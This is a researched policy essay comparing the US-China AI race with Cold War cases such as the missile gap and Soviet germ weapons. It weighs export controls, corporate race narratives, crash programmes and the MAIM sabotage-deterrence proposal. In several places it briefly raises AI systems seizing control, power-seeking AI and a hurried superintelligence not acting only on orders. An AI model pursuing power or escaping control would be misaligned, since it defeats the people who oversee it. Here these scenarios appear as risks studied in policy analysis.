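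This is strong evidence for the structural view as a prediction. Top American officials learned how small the Soviet force was, and the government kept building. The Soviet force also grew. A later estimate in State Department records projected 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, so a planner who had relied on the tiny force of 1961 would have been badly out of date within three years. It is hard to say how much of that growth was a response to the American build-up. According to War on the Rocks, some Cold War researchers came to worry that the idea of each side simply reacting to the other had led to deeply flawed American policy.

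McNamara's argument is weaker as advice. He calculated that 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, yet the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. Some surplus made sense, because a surprise attack might destroy many weapons before anyone could use them. But preparing for the worst was not enough to decide whether to build 500 Minuteman missiles or 1,000. He also needed some idea of what the Soviets were likely to do. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush to build also brought ICBMs sooner, which leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

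### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years, with American and foreign reporters watching. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), they had removed on-site inspections from an earlier British draft.

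A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year if war with the United States looked likely. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, but the West learned the programme's extent only after one of its scientific directors defected to Britain in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied to Western leaders that it existed, although the National Security Archive has published a 1990 memo informing him about it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

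Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme apparently thought the Americans were cheating. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a visit in August 1972 by the Soviet health minister to former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The minister complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists from secret Soviet laboratories later told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had all had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that American work on germ weapons was continuing, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. The usual story was that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which was almost impossible to disprove.

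American intelligence had itself told Moscow something similar. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they told the Soviets through a double agent that the United States was secretly keeping its biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

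Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the two leading historians of the programme, wrote in their 2012 book that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded in testimony to Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. These claims could both be true if Soviet leaders wanted a large programme anyway and made more anthrax because of the false reports. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and noted that Communist Party documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. But those documents were written 15 years or more after the decision and may contain little about its causes.

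Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had really stopped, but they may not have told anyone else. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for weapons they wanted, and two powerful men wanted this programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, was trying to revive Soviet genetics, which was years behind the West. He reportedly said that the party's Central Committee would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had colleagues who thought germ weapons were useless. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, since the United States had given up the weapons partly because they seemed to lack military value. Zilinskas suspects that Smirnov responded by insisting that the Americans were still working on germ weapons.

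The restraint in this episode was real and many people did not believe it, but their disbelief may not have caused the Soviet expansion. If the best-informed officials knew the truth and let others go on believing a useful falsehood, better reassurance from Washington would have achieved little. A two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union would also leave out one of the programme's motives, since many of its former scientists thought the likely target was China, whose army might have outnumbered Soviet forces along their shared border.

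Nixon's decision was also weak evidence of peaceful intentions. The United States gave up germ weapons, which it considered nearly useless, and kept its nuclear ones, as a hostile United States might also have done. Soviet cheating did little damage to American security because the United States could deter an attack without germ weapons of its own. Giving them up was therefore probably the right choice whether or not Moscow followed.

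### How writers on AI use these cases

Belfield and Ruhl compare warnings of an "AI gap" with China to the missile gap. They argue that leading American experts have twice rushed to beat a rival who was far behind, and that some of those experts came to see it as their greatest mistake. They see no reason to think today's experts are immune to the same error. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and that its rivals might then spend heavily trying to match abilities nobody has. Much like the specialists, Belfield and Ruhl recommend gathering much more intelligence about other countries' abilities and intentions, and assessing it soberly.

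They wrote in 2022 that the United States and its partners dominated the supply of chips, the most influential research and the competition for talent. The success of Chinese models since then has made that less reassuring, though it doesn't affect their account of earlier races. A bigger limitation is that they chose two historical examples in which the fears turned out to be exaggerated, and these can't show how often that happens. They accept that some sprints are justified. They don't discuss the Soviet germ programme, where the opposite error occurred, because for years a treaty made the world look safer than it was.

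*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them warnings. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that even a very secretive AI project would leak its main ideas, so rivals would stay close behind and leave the leader little time for safety research. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who hopes to use part of an American lead for such research.

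Other works examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet rejection to a belief that the plan was an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that they expect China or any other rival to react the same way to an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe find it striking that governments discussed such a plan at all. They argue that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led serious people to consider giving up a nuclear monopoly. A proponent of the structural view would reply that the plan failed. But as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, this is a single case, and nobody can rerun it to see whether a fairer offer would have succeeded.

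### Where the comparison breaks down

Hatz found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Minuteman missiles had no buyers outside government, so the United States could in principle have stopped at 500. AI companies have customers and investors. If the US government learned that China had no interest in superintelligence, American companies would still have good commercial reasons to build better models. The news might affect how many risks the government let them take, but it would not stop development. AI programmes are therefore even more likely than Cold War programmes to outlast the fears behind them, although the continued growth of a profitable industry is not evidence of a race in the strict sense.

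AI is also harder to count than missiles. The missile gap ended because missile bases are large, fixed and recognisable from above. Germ weapons were much easier to hide because the same equipment can make vaccines, so the Soviet Union could disguise its programme as civilian industry. Analysts in the 1950s wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had missiles they had found no evidence of, but the same assumption about its germ weapons would have been right in the 1970s.

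A giant cluster of chips is hard to hide, like a missile base, but a better way of training models is easier to hide, like the work of a biological laboratory, because a few people can develop it in an ordinary building. Seeing no sign of a Chinese crash programme is therefore somewhat reassuring if superintelligence requires enormous data centres, but much less so if the decisive step is a new idea.

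Restraint is harder with AI because AI is also useful in peacetime. Nixon gave up weapons the United States did not expect to use, but a government that gave up advanced AI would lose medical research, productivity and tax revenue as well as military power. Because it would be giving up more, its restraint would be a much more convincing signal than Nixon's, provided that others could verify it.

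McNamara could also say roughly when he had enough, because beyond a certain number of warheads, another one made little difference. That is partly why the superpowers could eventually agree to limits. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage has no obvious stopping point, because a slightly better system might be the one that matters. It also faces a danger that McNamara's planners did not. The surplus Minutemen were expensive and added to the risk of a terrible mistake, but they stayed in their silos unless someone ordered a launch. People who worry about losing control of AI doubt that a superintelligence built in a hurry would act only on orders.

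## Whether American firms and policy create the race they fear

McNamara's planners treated Soviet plans as something to estimate, but Soviet leaders could see the American missiles and may have built some of theirs in response. American officials face the same problem with China. If Chinese aims depend partly on what Washington does, an analyst with enough documents could report them accurately, but the report could go out of date because of how Washington acts on it.

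This is the second point on which the two views part. People who hold the structural view accept that each country reacts to the other, but think rivalry would start the process whatever anyone did. Many specialists think the United States has some choice about it. Their argument describes a loop:

1. Americans come to believe that China is racing to build AGI.
2. Washington restricts what China can buy, and Americans speed up their own work.
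3. Beijing takes this as an attempt to hold China back.
4. China invests more in AI and in making its own chips.
5. Americans see the investment and conclude that they were right.

Triolo called the idea of an arms race to AGI a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in The Cairo Review. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. The evidence is much better for some steps of this loop than for others.

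### From belief to controls

The American controls of October 2022 covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) call the scope of the controls sweeping because it included American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world.

Fear of China's progress in AI helped to produce the export controls. Transformer traces part of their history to the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In 2021 the commission warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. But the government issued its controls a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer officials worried about AGI than did later. Much of the official case concerned military uses, such as supercomputers that could model weapons, so the government might have issued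 similar controls even if it had never heard of AGI.

Belief in a race can also lead officials to loosen chip controls. The Trump administration talked about winning as much as its predecessor had, but David Sacks, then its chief AI adviser, thought winning meant getting the world to use American technology. He preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, because he thought a ban would encourage China to build its own. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently. Belief in a race seems to lead to controls mainly when officials also think that winning means reaching AGI first and that chips decide who does.

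Companies supply most of the American money for speeding up AI development. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, put the largest companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026. An observer in Beijing would find it hard to tell how much of that spending was meant to beat China rather than domestic competitors such as Google.

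### How Beijing took it

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, describe China's response to the controls, which included a complaint to the World Trade Organization and restrictions on exports of critical minerals. In December 2024, Washington added many more Chinese chip companies to its trade blacklist. Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

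Chinese diplomats have also said the controls are meant to hold other countries back. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Ambassador Zhang Jun, who in a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing other countries' development. A diplomat would probably make this complaint whether or not his government believed it, so the mineral bans are better evidence of its views.

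American talk of an AI race may weaken the people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but China could plausibly move toward racing in this way, without Xi changing his mind, if the people who advise caution lose influence. Something similar has happened in Washington, where conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists.

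Beijing's charge of "fearmongering" in September 2026 is hard to interpret. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. But Amodei also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

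Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on Monday that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented this as a comment on the calls to slow down and did not mention the chips. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) presented it as an answer to Amodei's call to curb China's abilities, and Guo's words are consistent with either reading.

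A country that is behind would normally welcome the leader's offer to slow down. Beijing's irritation makes more sense if Beijing objected to the chip restrictions, or expected pressure to slow down as well. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. If that is right, even an American proposal for restraint can intensify the race when it comes with a plan to keep China behind.

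Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, responded to the American warnings by wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the dangers Americans were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

### Would China have invested anyway?

The best evidence against the feedback argument is that China announced its ambitions long before October 2022. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed "to build China's first-mover advantage" in AI, as quoted in slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) in *AGI*. In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in the most important AI technologies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes a decade of planning to move technologies such as AI from civilian industry to the armed forces.

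The same is true of chips. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and the fund has raised money in three rounds. The "Made in China 2025" plan, released in 2015, aimed to replace many foreign components with Chinese ones.

| Year | Size of the round |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About 139 billion yuan |
| 2019 | About 204 billion yuan |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The second round was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the 2022 controls might explain the other 44 billion. Three figures are too few to prove this. The 2019 round also doesn't show what China would have done if left alone, because by then Washington had temporarily cut off one Chinese telecoms company, ZTE, and blacklisted another, Huawei.

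Earlier history doesn't show who started the race either. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan, but the Obama administration had published its own national strategy for AI research nine months earlier.

The export controls probably affected Chinese companies most. The Chinese government had wanted domestic chips for years, but companies had little reason to help until the controls restricted their access to better ones from Nvidia in 2022. Liu and Lee think that export controls often unintentionally strengthen China's self-reliance and research. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Biden-era limits were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

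This effect may be hard to undo, because a Chinese programme that an American restriction helped can continue after the restriction is lifted. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 to steer demand toward Chinese chipmakers.

But greater investment does not guarantee Chinese firms more advanced chips. David Feith, in a Hudson Institute piece, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.89 million on the American side. He adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. One speaker at a Johns Hopkins debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

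The controls have therefore probably made China more eager to make chips while reducing what it can do with AI for now. They may even have made it less eager to copy the American route to AGI, if Qian is right that the shortage made robots and factories more attractive to Chinese researchers.

Four years of American export controls have not led Beijing to gather its chips into a crash programme, which is a problem for writers who hold both that China is not racing to AGI and that American policy is pushing it to race. Both claims could still be true if China is reacting slowly, or if, as Triolo expects, it reacts more strongly once its leaders accept that AGI would be decisive. The clause on AGI in China's five-year plan of March 2026 might be an early sign of that reaction, or it might just reflect how much Chinese models had improved.

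### Ambition and reaction together

Even if China has had its own ambitions since 2014, it could still be reacting strongly to the United States. In his interwar models of arms races, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson assumed that each country's spending depends partly on its own reasons and partly on what its rival spends.

As a simplified example, suppose China would spend 40 units on AI if it ignored the United States, but adds half of whatever the Americans spend. The United States would spend 60 units on its own, and adds half of whatever China spends. Spending settles at about 93 units for China and 107 for the United States. More than half of China's spending is then a response to American spending, even though China had genuine ambitions of its own from the start.

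Suppose the United States would spend 60 and China 40 regardless of what the other did, and each added half of the other's total spending. China would spend about 93, which would fall to about 73 if the United States cut its 60 to 30. If each country instead added only a tenth of the other's spending, China would start at about 46, and the same American cut would lower that by just 3. If Chinese plans from before 2022 were found, they could confirm the 40, but they wouldn't show whether China's response was a half or a tenth, which is what an American official needs to know.

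Nobody has a good estimate of how strong this response is for AI, and it probably differs from one activity to another. The mineral bans and the push for domestic chips suggest a strong response in trade and manufacturing, while the lack of a crash programme suggests a much weaker one in the pursuit of AGI.

### When every result confirms the belief

The last step of the loop is the easiest to observe because Americans took it in public. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to scrap President Biden's order on AI safety.

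Jack Clark of Anthropic thought that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities and that the company was not a threat. But he said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it wanted, which was a reason to keep the export controls. People could therefore argue for fewer rules at home if a Chinese model was strong, and for continuing to hold China back if it was weak.

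Both men had reasonable grounds for their views. DeepSeek's success did show that the American lead was small, and a shortage of chips may well have limited the company. But if good and bad Chinese results both count in favour of racing, those results cannot correct a mistaken belief about China's aims. Testing that belief would require saying in advance what China would do if it were not racing, which could reasonably include refusing 750,000 good chips.

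### Who promotes the race story

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is a historical study of how technology companies have used the story of a race with China. It follows the story from 2017 through hearings, advertisements, company submissions, contracts and official appointments, and compares what people said about China with what they were asking for. Transformer's account draws heavily on the paper and is not independent of it, because one of the four wrote the account and another edits Transformer.

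| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition | Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors" |
| Scale AI, a defence contractor | More military spending on AI | China was spending three times as much on AI |
| Opponents of a California safety bill, 2024 | No compulsory safety tests | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
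| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules | More than 30 mentions of China in one submission |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" |

Some American firms have benefited from the AI race. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. A political fund that OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch has raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI.

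In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Nobody has since produced evidence of such a project.

This is good evidence that companies find the story useful, but weaker evidence that they created it or that it decided policy. Anthropic and Nvidia used the same race to argue for opposite rules on chips, so they could not both have gotten what they wanted. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says that government and the military, as well as industry, helped turn the story from an occasional talking point into an established position. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks find that officials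 and policy commentators largely drive the idea because they see AI as vital to national security. Some of the people companies lobbied may therefore have needed little persuading.

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had a stake in competition, and held information that outsiders lacked. The US Air Force did this during the missile gap. But an interested party can still be right, and its inside information is a reason to listen. OpenAI probably knows more than most officials about how good a Chinese rival's models are. It has no such advantage in knowing what the Politburo wants, so its claims about Chinese intentions deserve more suspicion.

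Not all the story's promoters are American, and Abiri thinks a similar process operates in Beijing. When the Chinese government finalized its 2023 rules on generative AI, it dropped the draft's plan to license every service in advance but kept security assessments and political controls on content. In People's Daily in 2025, the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. Abiri admits that the evidence on China is circumstantial because outsiders can't follow its internal debates. Still, the evidence suggests that some Chinese officials and scientists would have described AI as a race without Silicon Valley's help.

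### If China did not exist

The leading American laboratories might well be in just as much of a hurry if China had no AI industry at all. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk, in an email that came out in a later lawsuit, that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Altman's fear that Google, a California company, would get there first fits the strict definition of a race.

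Outsiders noticed the problem early. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) pointed to the money, prestige and market power that would go to whoever developed AI first. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) described companies' research groups competing for a small pool of talent while countries such as China announced ambitious goals. It warned that the story of a race, like an actual race, could do harm by encouraging people to cut corners on safety or by making conflict more likely.

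Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, arguing with Loke in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI, with "the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the race story replaces private firms competing for profits with national systems competing for power.

If this is right, China's intentions don't affect whether American companies race, but for a different reason than the structural view gives. If news came that Beijing had no interest in AGI, someone who holds the structural view would ignore it because Beijing might change its mind, while an American company's chief executive could ignore it because they were worried about Google.

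Herz's vicious circle arises among groups that nobody can restrain, but Congress has authority over American AI companies. It could require them all to meet the same safety standard on the same day, so that none would lose ground to another by being careful. Amodei, Altman and Musk all said in September 2026 that they favoured slowing down, which is roughly what one would expect if each would accept a limit that also applied to the others.

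The argument probably goes too far if it treats China as only an excuse. Fear of China has helped companies win government contracts and resist regulation, so it may have sped up a commercial race. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, mainly for energy, chips and data centres, shortly after writing that the free world's survival was at stake.

China also comes up whenever someone proposes limits on AI. Opponents of California's safety bill warned about China, and the governor vetoed the bill, though that doesn't prove the warning persuaded him. Graylin and Rosenwasser think American laboratories can no longer cite China as their reason for not slowing down, because Amodei endorsed binding pre-release tests in June 2026 and more than 700 Chinese models had already gone through a compulsory filing by the end of 2025.

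That argument is persuasive for tests but less so for a long pause. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind and a new rule delays every American model by one month, the American lead shrinks to five months and stays there. A two-year pause could use up the whole lead. Before agreeing to one, the American government would want to know whether China would pause too.

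## Which policies depend on the answer

A long pause is only one of the American government's options on AI, and China's aims matter much more to some options than to others. Suppose the official now has six proposals to judge. The table gives a judgement on each proposal in three cases: Beijing is racing to build superintelligence before the United States does, Beijing mainly wants AI throughout its economy and is content to follow the Americans at the frontier, or nobody in Washington can tell which is true.

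| Policy | China is racing to superintelligence | China wants wide economic use | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crash programme | Defensible only if a lead would be decisive and safe to hold | Harmful | Not yet |
| Chip export controls | Tight, if superintelligence is near | Narrow, aimed at military users | Moderate and steady |
| Protecting models from theft | Yes, urgently | Yes | Yes |
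| Threatening sabotage | Might deter, at some risk of war | Pointless and provocative | Too dangerous |
| Shared safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verified limit or pause | Badly needed, hard to get | Easier to get, less urgent | Worth preparing now |

Two of the entries contain an "if" because other things besides China's aims are in doubt. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) also ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence and whether rivals will be able to copy breakthroughs easily. Together with the question of China's aims, that makes three questions with two possible answers each, or eight possible worlds. An official who knew Beijing's aims would still have to choose a policy for four of them.

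### A government crash programme

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in detail against a crash programme. They list four beliefs behind the wish to race: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would bring a decisive advantage, that who gets that advantage matters enormously, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Only the last is about what China is doing. They accept all four for much of the paper and still conclude that racing is against a country's own interest.

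Most of their reasons are about AI. If researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its developers intend, that would remove the danger of AI seizing control, but the developers could still misuse it, and a frightened rival could still start a war to stop them. People might also hand over more decisions to machines because their competitors did. Dealing with those dangers takes laws, treaties and public argument, which more computing power does little to speed up. Racing also hurts the technical work. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

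Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with payoffs that change as it goes along.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A lead is less useful than it looks | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

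They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the ranking of the options is still informative. Even when a lead is less useful, racing is at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does, and better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Restraint is better only when they add the benefits of cooperation, and then only if the chance of Chinese restraint is above one-third. Because cooperation requires a willing partner, their case depends on China more than their list of dangers suggests.

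They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think that case is unrealistic, since a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. But supporters of a crash programme have that case in mind, and in it the programme is at least defensible. Even then, they would need to show that a lead would be decisive and that the United States could hold it safely.

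If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories, a crash programme does harm. The United States would accept the dangers of hurrying to beat a country that was not trying to win, and might persuade it to start racing. If nobody can tell what Beijing wants, the United States can hold off on the programme, because a Chinese attempt would probably need enormous data centres that Washington could see. Waiting is risky because an American programme would also take time to build, but a programme announced too early would be very hard to explain away to Beijing.

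Rendall and colleagues gave similar advice in October 2026. They share the specialists' doubts about a Chinese race, but they argue for restraint largely on other grounds. Their judgement that China does not yet appear bent on racing supports one part of their advice, the warning against provoking a race. If they are wrong about China, that warning would be much weaker, since nobody can provoke a race that has already begun. But their fears of war and of losing control of AI would remain, and would probably be more urgent if both countries were racing. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

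### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race partly so that it can "cash in" some of its lead to get safety right. A country could stop for six months to work on a problem if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two weeks ahead. Safety researchers may also need the most advanced models to study and to help with the research, so a slower country might learn less about how to control them. This is a serious argument, and it applies whether the country behind is racing or merely following.

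Rendall and colleagues doubt several of the plan's assumptions. China would have to let the Americans finish without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing more harm than the United States could bear. Washington would have to use its lead to work on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly might also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

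In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what Washington would do if the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, and Xi Jinping then declared a national emergency and started a crash programme. It could hack Chinese laboratories on a huge scale, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China catches up. Gwern wants supporters of a race to say which they would choose and why a real government would go through with it. Asking the AGI for ideas is not a plan if the government is unwilling to carry out any that would work.

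Aschenbrenner proposes using the American lead to set up an international safety regime on American terms. But the United States would also need that lead for safety work. If the lead is 12 months and the safety work takes nine, three months remain to get China to accept the regime. A longer lead would help, but it would also give China more time to notice and interfere.

The question is especially hard to answer if China is not racing, because an American victory could create the rival it was meant to defeat. If China is racing, a supporter of racing can reply that winning without a plan is better than losing. That reply is reasonable if coming second would be a disaster, which Fearon disputes.

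### Chip export controls

Sullivan called the December 2025 decision to license sales of H200 chips to China "nuts". According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), Sullivan and Feldman want controls tightened "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy and China is racing at full speed. That advice makes sense under those conditions, because China would put extra chips straight into the race and even a short delay could matter.

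Brookings argued against strict chip controls in February 2026, on the ground that AI progress had hit a wall. That premise is no longer tenable, because progress has continued quickly. In December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* put recursive self-improvement at the center of the debate about the controls. But the Brookings reasoning still holds if better chips do not lead to superintelligence, because strict controls would then mostly cost American companies sales in the world's biggest chip market. The historian Chris Miller, whom Brookings quotes, traces the 2022 controls to a conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. An official could believe that without having any opinion about Beijing's plans for superintelligence.

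If Beijing mainly wants economic growth, broad chip export controls are hard to justify, since they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Narrow controls still make sense because the Chinese army wants AI too. The H200 licences came with know-your-customer rules meant to prevent military use.

If nobody can tell what Beijing wants, Washington could sell chips it cannot recall, or impose restrictions that help build a Chinese chip industry it cannot dismantle. Because both mistakes are hard to undo, moderate controls that change little from year to year are the better choice. The H200 rules limited exports to China to half the volume sold to American customers, and a cap like that slows a rival without cutting it off. But Washington approved large sales in May 2026 and tightened its restrictions that November, which is a poor way to reassure a peaceful China or to hold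 back a racing one. Rhodium Group thinks a middle path is more likely than either making deals with Beijing or enforcing the controls robustly.

### Protecting models from theft

Better security for AI models is easier to recommend because it is useful whether China is racing the United States or following it. A stolen model could quickly erase an American lead if China is racing, and China has just as much reason to steal if its strategy is to copy the leader. Security also helps keep powerful models away from criminals, who are a threat whatever China intends.

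AI companies could improve their security a good deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would stop a determined operation by a well-equipped state. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

A locked model is probably the closest thing AI has to Jervis's fort, because the lock protects its owner but cannot be used to attack anyone. The comparison is imperfect because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, spying creates a dilemma for a crash programme. If China can steal from the programme, it keeps pace, and if it cannot, it may attack instead. But this is mainly a problem for a country trying to build superintelligence behind the lock. An American company that moved from level two to level four while developing AI at an ordinary pace would give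 Beijing much less reason for alarm.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Knowing this, each country would avoid trying. For American officials, the proposal means threatening Chinese projects and also accepting that China may threaten American ones.

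Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case where the United States is ahead and breaks the argument into three claims, with a rough probability for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If so, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (60 percent).

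Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. The first claim is about what Chinese leaders believe, and Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the probability of that first claim were 30 percent instead of 70, the total would fall to about 11 percent. A policy that looks purely strategic therefore depends quite heavily on a judgement about what Chinese leaders believe.

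In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that Washington should expect China's analysts to see the stakes in AI as clearly as American analysts do. This could wrongly assume that Chinese analysts think like American ones, but the warnings in *Qiushi* and from the minister of state security make the expectation more plausible than it was when they wrote. Even if the expectation is correct, analysts are not the people who would order an attack.

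Several critics doubt the threats would be stable even if both sides understood them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Its historical examples include the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Unlike China, neither target could answer with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes a data centre is training the most advanced AI yet and fires missiles at it.

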